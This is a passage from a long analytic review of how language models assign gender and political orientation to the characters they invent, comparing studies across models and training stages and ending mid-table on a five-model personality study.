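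The same model, GPT-4o mini, labelled all but one of 1,000 invented people liberal in the study by Wang, Brignac and colleagues, so there was almost no political variation to link to gender. The advertisement study could detect a link because the model often chose "moderate". A model's general political lean can therefore hide an association with gender, and a study that finds no difference between women and men should report how many characters of each gender fell outside the most common political category.

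### When the model answers a questionnaire

*The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) seems to contradict this result. Löhr and colleagues had eight models take the Political Compass Test, first without a persona and then as "a man", "a woman" or "a non-binary person", and let them only agree or disagree with each statement. They scored the answers on the test's two axes from −1 (always left-wing or libertarian) to 1 (always right-wing or authoritarian).

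The reported figures are how far each persona moved a model from its starting score. Each position below is that starting score plus the shift.

| Model and persona | Economic score | Social score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no persona | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Woman | −0.83 | −0.65 |
| Man | −0.92 | −0.74 |
| Non-binary person | −1.00 | −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3, no persona | −0.92 | −0.81 |
| Man | −0.92 | −0.81 |
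| Woman | −1.00 | −0.86 |
| Non-binary person | −1.00 | −0.86 |

Gemini's political position shifted left with every persona, and further with the male persona than with the female one. Llama's position hardly changed, which Löhr and colleagues describe as a near-absence of gender stereotyping.

Llama's small shift on the economic axis is hard to interpret because Llama started at −0.92 and could move only 0.08 further left. It moved that full distance when playing a woman or a non-binary person. It may have no gender stereotype on economic questions, or a strong one that the scale can't show. The social axis had a little more room, and the shift there was also small.

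The Gemini result is harder to explain, but its male and female personas differ by only about 0.08 on each axis. With this scoring formula, one changed answer among twelve right-wing statements moves the economic score by that much. The shift shared by all three personas is larger and has little to do with gender. Telling Gemini to answer as any person taking a test may be enough to change its answers. Comparing the man with the woman, rather than with Gemini answering as itself, isolates the effect of gender.

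Both studies can be right. GPT-4o mini could call a male candidate moderate and still reject nearly every right-wing statement if it answered a questionnaire as a man. The questionnaire has no moderate option, so a slight preference on each statement can add up to an extreme score. The studies also tested different models, and Llama, one of the models Löhr and colleagues tested, placed the woman to the left of the man.

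The non-binary persona most consistently produced the largest shift from the baseline across the models. Similarly, *The Personality Trap* reports that extreme personality scores made personas more often non-binary and more progressive. Race could matter more than gender here too. When Löhr and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to be a white person, it moved 0.61 to the right on the economic axis, the largest shift from any persona in the study.

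### When the prompt says more about the character

Both of these studies gave the model almost no information about the person, which left a lot of room for stereotypes. Prompts that include a political party or a speech produce a different pattern.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) studied debates between characters played by Llama 3.2 on abortion, climate change, gun violence and illegal immigration. Each debate had a Democrat, a Republican and a neutral American, and another model scored their attitudes from 1 to 7. Female Republicans took more right-leaning positions than male Republicans on every topic except climate change. When the characters knew each other's gender, the difference averaged 0.32 points, although female Republicans became more left-leaning when they debated two men.

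Further debates included two characters from the same party and a neutral one. Female Democrats disagreed more strongly than male Democrats with the claim that immigrants take American jobs (median scores of 2.78 and 2.35 against 3.47 and 3.01), which places the women further left. Male Republicans agreed more strongly than female Republicans with banning what the prompt called partial birth abortions (6.43 and 6.79 against 5.64 and 5.82), so the men were more conservative on this question.

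Making a character female therefore doesn't reliably move her to the left once the prompt states her party. Sometimes it seems to strengthen the party's position instead. This is compatible with the advertisement study, because female characters could be more liberal overall if the model makes more of them liberals, even if its conservative women are as conservative as its conservative men.

The debate results are weaker evidence, though. GPT-4 wrote the detailed personas and rewrote them to add "gender-specific perspectives", so the female Republican may differ from the male one in more than gender. The researchers also ran only ten debates per setup and compared many setups.

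A real speech gives a model much more information than a party label does. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models speeches from the European Parliament and asked how each speaker had voted. In one run they told the models that every speaker was a man, and in another that every speaker was a woman. GPT-4o's accuracy was about 83.7 percent in both runs.

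Mistral Large was more sensitive to the gender label than Llama 3.2. Its accuracy fell from 77.8 percent when every speaker was labelled a man to 70.6 percent when every speaker was labelled a woman, while Llama 3.2's fell from 67.6 to 63.3 percent. Both models lost more accuracy on votes against a proposal than on votes for one, as would be expected if they associated women with supporting proposals. Such an association would be a stereotype about agreeableness more than about political leaning.

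These results suggest that gender affects a character's politics most when the prompt gives few other details, at least for stronger models like GPT-4o. If so, the political gap between genders should be wider for one-line personas than for characters with long backstories. No single study has measured this gap while varying the amount of detail, and the comparison here mixes different models and tasks.

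### From politics to gender

Yang and colleagues also tested the reverse by removing all information about the speaker and having the models predict the speaker's gender from the speech. GPT-4o was right 61.0 percent of the time. Men gave 59.0 percent of the speeches, so always answering "male" would have been right nearly as often.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2, mostly guessed "man". It labelled 71 percent of the women as men and only 18 percent of the men as women. GPT-4o divided its guesses more evenly, so its reasons for choosing one gender or the other are more interesting.

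Yang and colleagues read 200 wrong guesses about gender that GPT-4o had made with high confidence, along with its explanations. It was more likely to mistake members of the far-left group for women, because of themes such as equity and justice. It mistook conservatives for men because their arguments sounded critical or structured. The advertisement study found the same link in the other direction, from gender to politics.

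The researchers give no rates for this pattern, and a sample of errors leaves out every speech where GPT-4o guessed correctly. Such a sample would miss any cases where the model applied the same rule to left-wing women and was right. The dataset is public and records each speaker's political group, so a table of GPT-4o's guesses by group for all the speeches would show whether the pattern is general and how strong it is.

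Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ParlAI Vote*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, counted the cues in 792 of GPT-4o's confident errors. The most common was "assertive", which appeared 515 times as a reason to guess "male". "Emotional" appeared 183 times as a reason to guess "female". Topics mattered as well:

| Topic in the explanation | Women taken for men | Men taken for women |
| --- | --- | --- |
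| Economic | 145 | 31 |
| Geopolitical | 63 | 5 |
| Human rights | 3 | 65 |
| Women's rights | 0 | 33 |

These counts suggest that GPT-4o may not be linking gender to ideology directly. If far-left members talk more about rights and conservatives more about trade and security, a link between topic and gender would look like a link between party and gender. Differences in tone could have the same effect. Comparing left-wing and right-wing speeches on the same topic would help separate these explanations.

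A model's stated reasons also may not be what determined its answer. GPT-4o had to give a rationale, and it could easily have produced "assertive" after choosing "male".

Guessing who gave a real speech is also a different task from inventing a character. In the stories Chen and colleagues collected, GPT-4o made most of the workers women, so it might make a conservative activist a woman too. A more direct test would be to ask a model for stories about a progressive activist and a conservative activist, without specifying gender, and count how many of the activists in each set are women.

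### Is the gap wider than in real life?

American women are more liberal than American men, so a model that gave its characters the same gap would be copying a real difference. To measure exaggeration, divide the gap among generated characters by the gap among real people:

exaggeration = (share of generated women − share of generated men) / (share of real women − share of real men)

A value of 1 means the two gaps are equal, and 2 means the model's gap is twice as wide. A negative value means the model has reversed the difference.

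In the advertisement study, the gap between women and men in liberal labels was about 26 percentage points. Axios' *Political gender gap grows as young women move left* (2024) cites Gallup figures showing that 40 percent of American women aged 18 to 29 called themselves liberal, compared with 25 percent of men the same age. The study's gap was therefore about 1.7 times the real gap of 15 points. Given the small number of faces in the study, a plausible range for this ratio is roughly 1.3 to 2.2.

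The result depends heavily on the baseline. Axios reports that the gap among young adults was five times larger than in 2000, which puts the 2000 gap at about 3 points. With that baseline, the same labels would give an exaggeration of nearly 9. *Ahead of the Midterms, Are Gen Z Women and Men Diverging Politically?* (Deckman, 2026) reports that women under 30 have become far more liberal since 2000, while young men's views have largely stayed steady.

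The political gap between women and men also varies with age. PRRI's *Young Americans’ Partisanship and Ideology*, which reports a large 2025 survey, found that women were less conservative than men in most age groups, but that the gap largely disappeared between the ages of 30 and 49. For a 40-year-old character, the formula would divide by a number close to zero, making a small difference between generated women and men look very large. In such cases it is better to report the two gaps separately.

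The choice of label can reverse the conclusion. In PRRI's survey, 33 percent of men and 23 percent of women aged 18 to 29 called themselves conservative. The table compares the model with real people on both labels. Each odds ratio has the group that uses the label more often in the numerator.

| | Women | Men | Gap | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal, GPT-4o mini | 57.6% | 31.3% | 26 points | 3.0 |
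| Liberal, Americans aged 18–29 | 40% | 25% | 15 points | 2.0 |
| Conservative, GPT-4o mini | 0.2% | 2.7% | 2.6 points | 16 |
| Conservative, Americans aged 18–29 | 23% | 33% | 10 points | 1.6 |

For the conservative label, the model's gender gap in percentage points is only about a quarter of the real one, so by the formula the model understates the difference. By odds ratio, it greatly overstates the difference. Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the model almost never called anyone conservative, and two shares near zero can't be many percentage points apart, even when their odds ratio is large. The odds ratio is also based on only 7 conservative labels among 3,926 texts about women.

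The near absence of conservatives is a bigger departure from reality than the gender gap. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* gives the 2025 averages for all American adults as 35 percent conservative, 33 percent moderate and 28 percent liberal. Of the model's labels for women and men together, 1 percent were conservative, 54 percent moderate and 45 percent liberal. Half of the faces were Black, so the sample doesn't match the American public, but the model labeled even the white candidates conservative only 3 percent of the time.

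Voters may also be the wrong comparison, because the people in the advertisements were running for office and the political gap between women and men is wider among politicians than among voters. In the Congress elected in 2024, most of the women are Democrats and most of the men are Republicans. It would therefore be reasonable to guess that a woman on an American campaign poster is liberal. Compared with candidates, GPT-4o mini might not exaggerate the gap at all, and the advertisement study can't rule this out.

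Compared with the general public, GPT-4o mini probably exaggerates how much more likely women are than men to be liberal. The figure of 1.7 should not be applied to stories or other models, because it comes from one small model, one type of prompt and a baseline of young adults.

### Do models copy groups or beliefs about groups?

Models learn from what women and men write about themselves and from what other people write about them. If people overestimate the political gap between women and men, a model could reproduce that exaggerated gap instead of the actual one.

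*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model can play a Democrat or a Republican. The persona's binding is deep if the model answers as a real member of the group would, and shallow if it answers as outsiders imagine a member would. Party politics is a good test case because surveys have measured both partisans' actual views and the other party's misperceptions of them. For example, Americans overestimate how willing the other party's supporters are to undermine democracy for their party's benefit.

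In one survey, partisans rated both parties' supporters on traits such as morality and intelligence. Real Democrats rated Democrats 1.63 points more favourably than Republicans rated Democrats. When researchers gave five base models personas written as lists of demographic questions and answers, including party, this gap was only 0.05 to 0.69 points. Personas written as long life-story interviews raised it to between 0.70 and 1.26. These models understated the hostility between the parties, so models do not always exaggerate it.

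A more elaborate method, in which GPT-4o first analysed the life story from the viewpoint of experts such as a psychologist, came closer to the real gaps. The gap was 1.26 for ratings of Democrats and 1.49 for ratings of Republicans, compared with 1.63 and 1.61 among real people. But answers varied far too little among the generated members of each party. As a result, Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap by the spread of answers within the groups, was 3.6 and 3.8 instead of 2.2 and 2.3.

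A model can also exaggerate the political difference between women and men by giving each group too little variety, which a comparison of averages would miss. Its women and men could have average views exactly as far apart as in real life, even if nearly all the women were mildly progressive and nearly all the men mildly conservative. The views of real women and men overlap a great deal, but a reader of the model's stories would meet hardly any conservative women.

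A model that always picks the likeliest answer could also show too little variety, so low variety doesn't prove that a model is copying outsiders' beliefs. Kang and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Angelina Wang and co-authors, who found in 2025 that models given explicit demographic labels tend to answer the way outsiders talk about a group. This fits the advertisement study, where the face was little more than a demographic label. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that Americans tend to assume women are further left than men, and that such assumptions affect how people judge candidates with identical positions.

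Testing whether a model learned its political gender gap from popular belief requires comparing three numbers: the real gap, the gap people believe exists, and the gap among generated characters. The first is available for young Americans and the third for GPT-4o mini. A survey could supply the second by asking people what percentage of young women and of young men call themselves liberal. If their estimates were about 26 points apart, that would support the idea that the model learned the belief. If they were about 15 points apart, the model's wider gap would need another explanation.

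## Whether the links come from pretraining or from post-training

A model could learn to write progressive women and moderate men from the web pages in its pretraining data or from the much smaller set of examples that developers use in post-training. No study has yet tracked how the link between gender and politics develops during a model's training. Researchers have tracked gender and politics separately, and their results suggest somewhat different answers.

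### The argument that post-training did it

Papers on finished models often attribute a skew in their characters to post-training. For that conclusion to follow, three things have to be true:

1. The base model lacks the skew.
2. The skew appears at a later stage of training.
3. Nothing else that could affect the result changed between the two measurements.

Even if post-training produced the skew, it wouldn't follow that developers wanted it, since training on preferred responses also reinforces their incidental features. Post-training may also explain only part of the skew, because the base model may already have some of it.

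The last condition causes the most trouble, because researchers usually have to prompt a base model differently from an assistant.

### Early evidence from finished models

In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave three OpenAI models 20 pairs of sentences, misspelled as if a schoolchild had written them, and asked each model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. Most pairs contrasted a feminine stereotype with a masculine one, such as wanting to be a nurse or a firefighter, and three pairs stated the child's gender outright. Each model answered ten times per sentence. In the scores below, 0 means the model always chose the stereotypical gender and 1 means it always chose the opposite.

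| Model | Feminine sentences | Masculine sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 |

GPT-3.5 made the future firefighter a girl every time. It even generated a girl in nine of ten runs for a child who had drawn "ourselfs" as a boy with blonde curls.

Fulgu and Capraro attribute the asymmetry to post-training. They argue that it is too extreme and consistent to come from the training text alone, that models without post-training tend to be less inclusive, and that GPT often mentioned diversity when asked about its choices. But they didn't test a base model, so their claim about what one would do rests on general observations. A model's explanation of its own answer is also weak evidence about what produced the answer.

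They suggest that the models reflect a culture which encourages girls to take up boys' pursuits more than the reverse. A simpler explanation would also fit, which is that training made the models more likely to choose a female writer for every sentence. Suppose a model starts out giving feminine sentences a female writer 90 percent of the time and masculine sentences 10 percent of the time, and training then multiplies the odds of a female writer by ten for both. The shares become 99 and 53 percent, and the scores become 0.01 and 0.53, close to those of GPT-3.5. This would look like selective inclusiveness in the test because the female share for feminine sentences was already high and could rise only slightly.

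Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which wrote mostly female workers, with GPT-2 XL, a model without post-training whose protagonists were male in 82.0 percent of stories. They treat the difference as evidence that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (a post-training method that rewards responses people prefer) created the female majority.

Comparing GPT-2 XL with GPT-4o can't isolate a cause, because the models differ in almost every way, including post-training. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and has about 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-4o is a much more capable model from 2024 with different training data. The relevant comparison would be between GPT-4o and its own base model, which OpenAI has not released. GPT-2 XL's results do show that training on English web text doesn't inevitably produce a female majority.

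### One model at four stages

In October 2026, Gadhia and colleagues published a much better test. They took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at four points in its training: as a base model, after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. At each point, the model wrote about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. Half of the 19,200 narratives came from prompts that stated the person's gender. The other half show which gender the model chose when the prompt didn't state one.

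The odds of a female character rose at every stage. The percentages in this table are calculated by applying each published odds ratio to three starting percentages.

| Stage | Odds ratio against the base model (95% interval) | Starting from 10% women | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 2.31 (1.72–3.11) | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| DPO | 2.77 (1.65–4.65) | 24% | 73% | 92% |
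| RLVR | 3.14 (2.14–4.62) | 26% | 76% | 93% |

An occupation that the base model split evenly would therefore end up about 76 percent female. Most of that change had happened by the end of SFT. The three intervals overlap a great deal, so the evidence that the female share kept rising after SFT is weaker than the evidence that it rose overall.

For Olmo 3, post-training appears to have enlarged a skew that the base model already had. Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15 occupations from a list of 84, and for nearly all 84, the share of women among the base model's characters was higher than in American labour statistics.

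The original skew may not have come from ordinary web text, because the base model had already trained on some assistant-style examples. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the 100 billion tokens in the second part of base training included 1.1 billion from Tulu 3 SFT, an earlier collection of post-training examples, and 5.0 billion from Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions. Recent web pages may also contain stories that chatbots wrote. The institute released intermediate versions of the base model, so researchers could check whether the female skew was present before the model trained on the instruction data.

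### The prompt changed too

The base model had to continue a narrative that broke off after words such as "The mechanic is", while the later versions were simply told to write a narrative.

This could matter because an assistant is free to open with "Maria wiped the grease from her hands", whereas the base model has to finish a sentence about a mechanic. Both prompts also invited the model to fill in missing details and gave name, gender and ethnicity as examples, so the models were more or less asked to specify gender. A model trained to follow instructions may do so more reliably. The analysis leaves out narratives with no identifiable gender, so if the base model left gender open more often, the remaining narratives from the two models might not be comparable.

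SFT, DPO and RLVR all received the same prompt, so the change of prompt doesn't affect comparisons among them. Dividing 3.14 by 2.31 gives an odds ratio of 1.36 between RLVR and SFT, enough to move a share from 50 to 58 percent. The larger jump, from the base model to SFT, coincided with the change of prompt. Giving all four versions the base model's prompt would show how much of that jump came from training, since assistants can also continue text.

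Post-training could also add women without making the model favour them more, by making its choices more predictable. Lowering the temperature has much the same effect, and in this study lower temperatures produced more women. Gadhia and colleagues measured the average uncertainty of the models' next-token choices and found that it rose slightly after post-training, which counts against this explanation. But the average covers every word in the narrative, so the choice of a name or pronoun could still have become more predictable.

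### Searching the fine-tuning data

If SFT taught Olmo 3 to write more women, the SFT data should contain a cause. Gadhia and colleagues counted gendered words such as "she", "aunt" and "king" in that data and found 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, a female surplus of 7.7 percent. A model that copied this ratio would have odds of 1.08 in favour of women, far too low to explain an odds ratio of 2.31.

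They also checked which gender the data associated with each of the 15 occupations. Most were predominantly male, which is the opposite of the pattern to be explained.

However, the occupation check is less informative than it looks, because the classifier was applied to the user's side of each conversation, and SFT usually trains a model only on the responses. If users mention male engineers and the responses invent female ones, the model would learn to write female engineers while the audit would record male ones.

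The fiction among the responses is a more promising place to look. The *Elias* investigation found that many stories in Olmo 3's post-training data trace back to people's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's models write mostly female workers, so Olmo could have learned to do the same by imitation. Word counts over the whole SFT collection could easily hide this, because much of the collection has nothing to do with invented people. Counting the main characters in those stories would not take much work.

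### An earlier Olmo with a male skew

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied the first generation of the same model family and found the opposite skew in the base model. For each of 220 occupations, they first sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma, the model's pretraining data, and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The most female was "homemaker", at 84.8 percent.

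The study then collected more than 3 million texts from the base model, an SFT version and an Instruct version also trained with DPO. The base model closely followed its training data, Dolma, but generated even fewer female characters. The SFT version was more balanced, and the Instruct version overrepresented women in most occupations.

The next table gives the distance from an even split between women and men, in percentage points. It doesn't show which gender was ahead.

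| Occupations | Base | SFT | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing and mathematics | 37 | 1 | 18 |
| Construction and extraction | 43 | 28 | 23 |
| Healthcare support | 2 | 25 | 37 |
| All occupations | 35 | 21 | 25 |

Before post-training, characters in healthcare support were split almost evenly between men and women, while those in construction were heavily male. After post-training, healthcare support was lopsided towards women and construction was closer to balance. A general shift towards women would produce both changes. Male-dominated occupations still had the lowest shares of women after post-training, so the order of the occupations partly survived.

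The base version of this model had no female skew, and the skew appeared later. However, Thaler and colleagues had to prompt the base model with unfinished sentences and the other two with questions. Within each model, neutral, positive and negative wording made very little difference, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't test the change from an unfinished sentence to a question.

Thaler and colleagues' audit of the post-training data suggests that counting gendered words can mislead. The SFT examples were 61 percent male, a lower share than in the pretraining data, which could explain a move towards balance. The DPO data also leaned male, yet the model leaned female after DPO. They point out that the accepted answers had a smaller gender imbalance than the rejected ones (12.8 against 20.4 percent). DPO works on the contrast between the two, so it can push the model towards women even when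 the accepted answers have more men than women, if the rejected answers have even more men.

In two separate studies, the first Olmo base model wrote too few women and the third wrote too many. This may be because the pretraining data and the amount of instruction text in base training changed between the models. But the difference may also come from the studies' methods, since they used different prompts and Thaler and colleagues counted a text only if all its gendered words pointed to the same gender. Running both base models on the same prompts would show whether the reversal is real. If it is, changes before post-training can turn a male skew into a female one, and we can infer little from a finished model's female majority about which stage produced it.

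### Avoiding gender altogether

Post-training may also affect whether a model assigns a gender at all. When Wan and colleagues had models rate the gender associations of physical features, some models declined to give a proper rating. One reply was that non-binary people "can have any eye shape, just like anyone else." Such replies came almost entirely from Gemini 3 Flash and the instruction-tuned open models. The base versions of those open models gave few or none.

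This is reasonably good evidence that post-training teaches models to avoid some statements about gender. Part of the contrast could be a matter of ability, because a base model given a rating scale is likely to continue with a number whatever the question. Rating eye shapes is also very different from writing a story.

Finkley and colleagues suspected that training of this kind explains why so many talking animals are called "it". Their prompt is well suited to testing this because it is an unfinished sentence about a bear, which a base model can continue without any changes to the prompt. Olmo 3 was the most neutral of their six models, and its base version is public. If the base model also writes "it" for most of its bears, the neutrality does not come from post-training.

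### The share can shift while the stereotypes stay

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 versions of various models saved during training and found that stereotypes appear early in pretraining and then change little, even through post-training. This finding seems to conflict with the Olmo results.

The main tests give a model two sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and record which has the higher probability after adjusting for length. For example, one sentence might say that Italy is full of lazy people and the other that it is full of diligent people. For a model with no preference, the stereotyped sentence would have the higher probability in half the pairs. On one set of pairs, this figure for a small Olmo 2 model was 46 percent before training and 58 percent after 20,000 training steps. Preferences rose most sharply in roughly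 the first 7 percent of pretraining, and were stronger for words that often occurred together in the pretraining data.

Yahia and colleagues also disrupted a model's processing of the word that triggers a stereotype, then restored part of that processing with internal values from another version of the same model. Values from the base model worked about as well in the post-trained version as its own did, and vice versa. Post-training therefore seems to leave the underlying representation of the stereotype mostly intact.

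The conflict largely disappears once we separate the share of women from the pattern of associations. Many of these sentence pairs keep the subject the same and change only the description. If post-training made every character more likely to be female, a test that fixes the subject and compares "lazy" with "diligent" wouldn't detect it. The Olmo studies count how many women a model writes, and they also found that the ordering of jobs by share of women largely survived post-training. It is plausible that pretraining establishes which roles go with which gender, and that post-training then raises the number of women in all of them.

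The pattern of associations matters more to the link between gender and politics than the overall share does. If political stereotypes follow the same pattern as the others, the link should already exist in the base model. This is an extrapolation, because none of these tests covered the politics of women and men.

In part of this study, Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data, which is closer to a true experiment than comparing finished models. Removing Reddit from one data mixture brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both sets of sentence pairs. Removing Flan, the instruction collection that later went into Olmo 3's base training, lowered the overall stereotype score on one of the two sets.

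In a separate comparison of ten models that differed only in their random starting point, overall scores on one set of sentence pairs differed by at most about 4 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19. Chance alone can therefore produce large differences between training runs on a narrow attribute. Showing that one base model links women to progressive politics and another doesn't would require more than one training run of each.

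### Political content in the training data

Several researchers have looked for the source of models' left-leaning answers in the training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

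| Data | Where developers used it | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, second part of base training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
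| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones at every stage of training. Post-training data contain less political content, but that content is more one-sided. On a test set of news articles, the classifiers missed more of the left-leaning documents than of the right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher.

Ceron and colleagues then measured the political stances in the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They reworded each statement many times and collected 2,160 answers per statement. They grouped the answers into eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, and compared them with the stances in the training documents. The average correlation was 0.88. For Olmo 3, it was already 0.91 to 0.92 in the base model and reached 0.96 after SFT. Falcon's base model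 had a correlation of 0.88. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, and many of its answers were invalid.

They conclude that the match between data and opinions is already established in pretraining, but note that a correlation doesn't prove the data caused the opinions. There is solid evidence that the base models' training data leans left. The correlations are weaker evidence of where the models' opinions came from than their size suggests.

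Each correlation uses eight data points, one per policy issue. The left tends to support four of these policies, such as expanding environmental protection, and to oppose others, such as restricting migration. Any two sources that lean left will therefore be positively correlated across these issues, even if they have little else in common.

The collections of pretraining data are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances, so a model trained on one would probably match the others nearly as well. Ceron and colleagues could check this by correlating Falcon's answers with the data used for Olmo. If that correlation is also around 0.9, the method can't identify which text a model learned from, and it can hardly distinguish pretraining data from post-training data with the same political leaning.

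Correlation also doesn't measure how strong an opinion is. If a base model's stance on every issue were exactly one third as strong as its assistant's, both would have the same correlation with the data. Ceron and colleagues report that base models showed only weak stances. A high correlation in the base model therefore doesn't rule out that post-training made the lean much stronger.

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) asked eight models more specific questions, about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They also searched five collections of pretraining data for documents on the same subjects. The models' answers followed the documents' leanings but showed no strong correlation with the opinions of surveyed Americans. Xu and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the answers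 and post-training data.

This evidence supports an origin in pretraining, but it has limits. All eight models had already gone through post-training, so the study can't show what their base versions would have answered. Xu and colleagues searched the actual training data for only the two Olmo models. For the other six, they used the nearest public substitute or had none. They may also have found no correlation with post-training data because a collection of maths problems and chat requests probably contains few documents about lethal injection.

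### Why base models look more centrist

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared base models with assistants on four measures: whether their wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, which policies they recommended, how positively they wrote about 290 public figures, and how they scored on three political quizzes. The assistants leaned left on all four. The base models leaned mildly left on the first three and scored near the centre on the quizzes. When Rozado combined the measures, every base model was less biased than the least biased assistant.

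On its face, this is good evidence that post-training strengthens the lean. But Rozado cautions that base models often write incoherently, which makes any lean harder to measure and may make it look smaller than it is.

Post-training could make a model appear more left-leaning just by teaching it to understand more questions. Suppose a base model understands 40 percent of the questions and gives a left-leaning answer to 80 percent of those. It answers the rest at random, with half of those answers leaning left, so 62 percent of its answers lean left overall. If post-training then teaches it to understand every question without changing its political preference, the figure rises to 80 percent. The measured lean more than doubles, from 12 to 30 points above an even split.

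Rozado's earlier *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) makes the same point about political quizzes. Clear preferences appeared only in models that had gone through SFT, but they could have come from the pretraining data and become visible once the models could answer properly. The paper adds that this could happen even if the fine-tuning was politically neutral, and that the results don't show that companies deliberately put political views into their models.

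Olmo 3's fine-tuning data were not politically balanced, as the ratio of 6.28 shows, so post-training may well have strengthened the lean. Rozado's 2025 comparison also includes two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, that had extra training on politically slanted text. Each moved in the intended direction, which shows that later training can change a model's politics, but not how much of an ordinary assistant's lean comes from such training.

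Researchers could score only the base model's coherent replies to test whether post-training strengthens a political preference or just makes the answers clearer. If those replies lean as far left as the assistant's, post-training has mostly made an existing preference visible, but if they lean less far left, it has strengthened that preference.

### From opinions to characters

These political studies all prompt a model for its opinions or for political text, and none has it invent a person. A model whose answers favor a larger welfare state may still make the shopkeepers it invents conservative. The earlier experiments with simulated voters found that a political lean can arise either when a model writes a persona or when it reads one.

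To find out whether post-training changes the link between characters' gender and politics, researchers need to measure that link before and after post-training. Measuring only the characters' politics at each training stage wouldn't be enough, because a leftward shift among both women and men can leave the odds ratio between gender and politics unchanged.

Olmo 3 makes this feasible. Researchers could give all four versions the same unfinished profile, with the gender stated and the political orientation left blank, and fit a logistic regression:

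log odds of being progressive = *a* + *b* × woman + *c* × post-trained + *d* × (woman × post-trained)

Here "woman" and "post-trained" are each 1 or 0. The odds ratio between gender and politics is *e* raised to the power *b* in the base model and *e* raised to the power *b* + *d* after post-training. The coefficient *c* measures a leftward shift that women and men share. If *d* is zero, post-training did not change the link between gender and politics, even if the model now writes more progressive characters.

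The samples would have to be fairly large. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each version, and politics split roughly evenly, the study would usually detect a rise in the odds ratio from 2 to about 2.9. With 200 of each, it could easily miss a doubling of the odds ratio. Generating the same profiles without specifying a gender would show whether the pattern holds when the model chooses both attributes.

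There is some evidence that post-training can affect narratives about women and men differently, beyond changing how many characters are women or men. In the half of the Olmo 3 study where the prompt stated a gender, Gadhia and colleagues measured how much narratives from the same prompt differed in content. The base model's narratives about women were somewhat more varied than those about men. SFT then increased variety by 0.99 standard deviations for men but only 0.27 for women, which left the narratives about women less varied by about half a standard deviation. DPO and RLVR didn't make the narratives about women the more varied ones again.

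The measure covers content in general, not politics specifically. But if the women's political views also became more uniform, readers would notice the gap between women and men more, even if the average views of the two groups were no further apart. Most of these differences between women and men disappeared when the model chose the gender itself, so a finding about characters whose gender the user specifies may not apply to those a model invents freely.

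## How model families and versions differ

Developers train their models on different data and with different post-training methods, so their models probably don't all generate the same kinds of characters. Each brand covers many models, so a test of one model from each brand can't show whether the brand matters. Yet people usually describe the differences by brand, as in "Claude writes more women than Llama".

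### What a family effect would be

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. A family effect is a difference between families that holds across their versions when the rest of the test stays the same.

An apparent difference between model families can have other causes. One is the version tested, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 differed in how often they gave talking animals a gender. Model size, training stage and the language of the prompt can also matter. So can the way researchers access a model, because a chat website may add a hidden system prompt that direct access leaves out.

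Suppose two GPT models make 20 and 70 percent of their characters conservative, and two Claude models make 30 and 60 percent conservative. Both families average 45 percent, so there is no family effect. Researchers who tested only the first GPT model and the second Claude model would report a 40-point gap between the families. To find a family effect, researchers need to test at least two models from each of several families, and the gap between families has to be large compared with the gaps within them.

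### Five models and the same questionnaires

*The Personality Trap* comes fairly close to this design, with two GPT models, two Llama models and one Claude model. The researchers started with 826 completed copies of a personality questionnaire with 24 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you a worrier?" GPT-4o had filled them in for an earlier study while playing imaginary people, 79 percent of them women, who were about 19 years old. The five models received the answers but not the people's ages or genders.

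For each questionnaire, the researchers had a model write a biography and fill in a form with fields for gender and political orientation. The fields were open-ended, and the researchers grouped the answers afterwards. They ran the full set of questionnaires ten times per model, so each row below is based on 8,260 personas.

| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | Conservative | Centre | Progressive |
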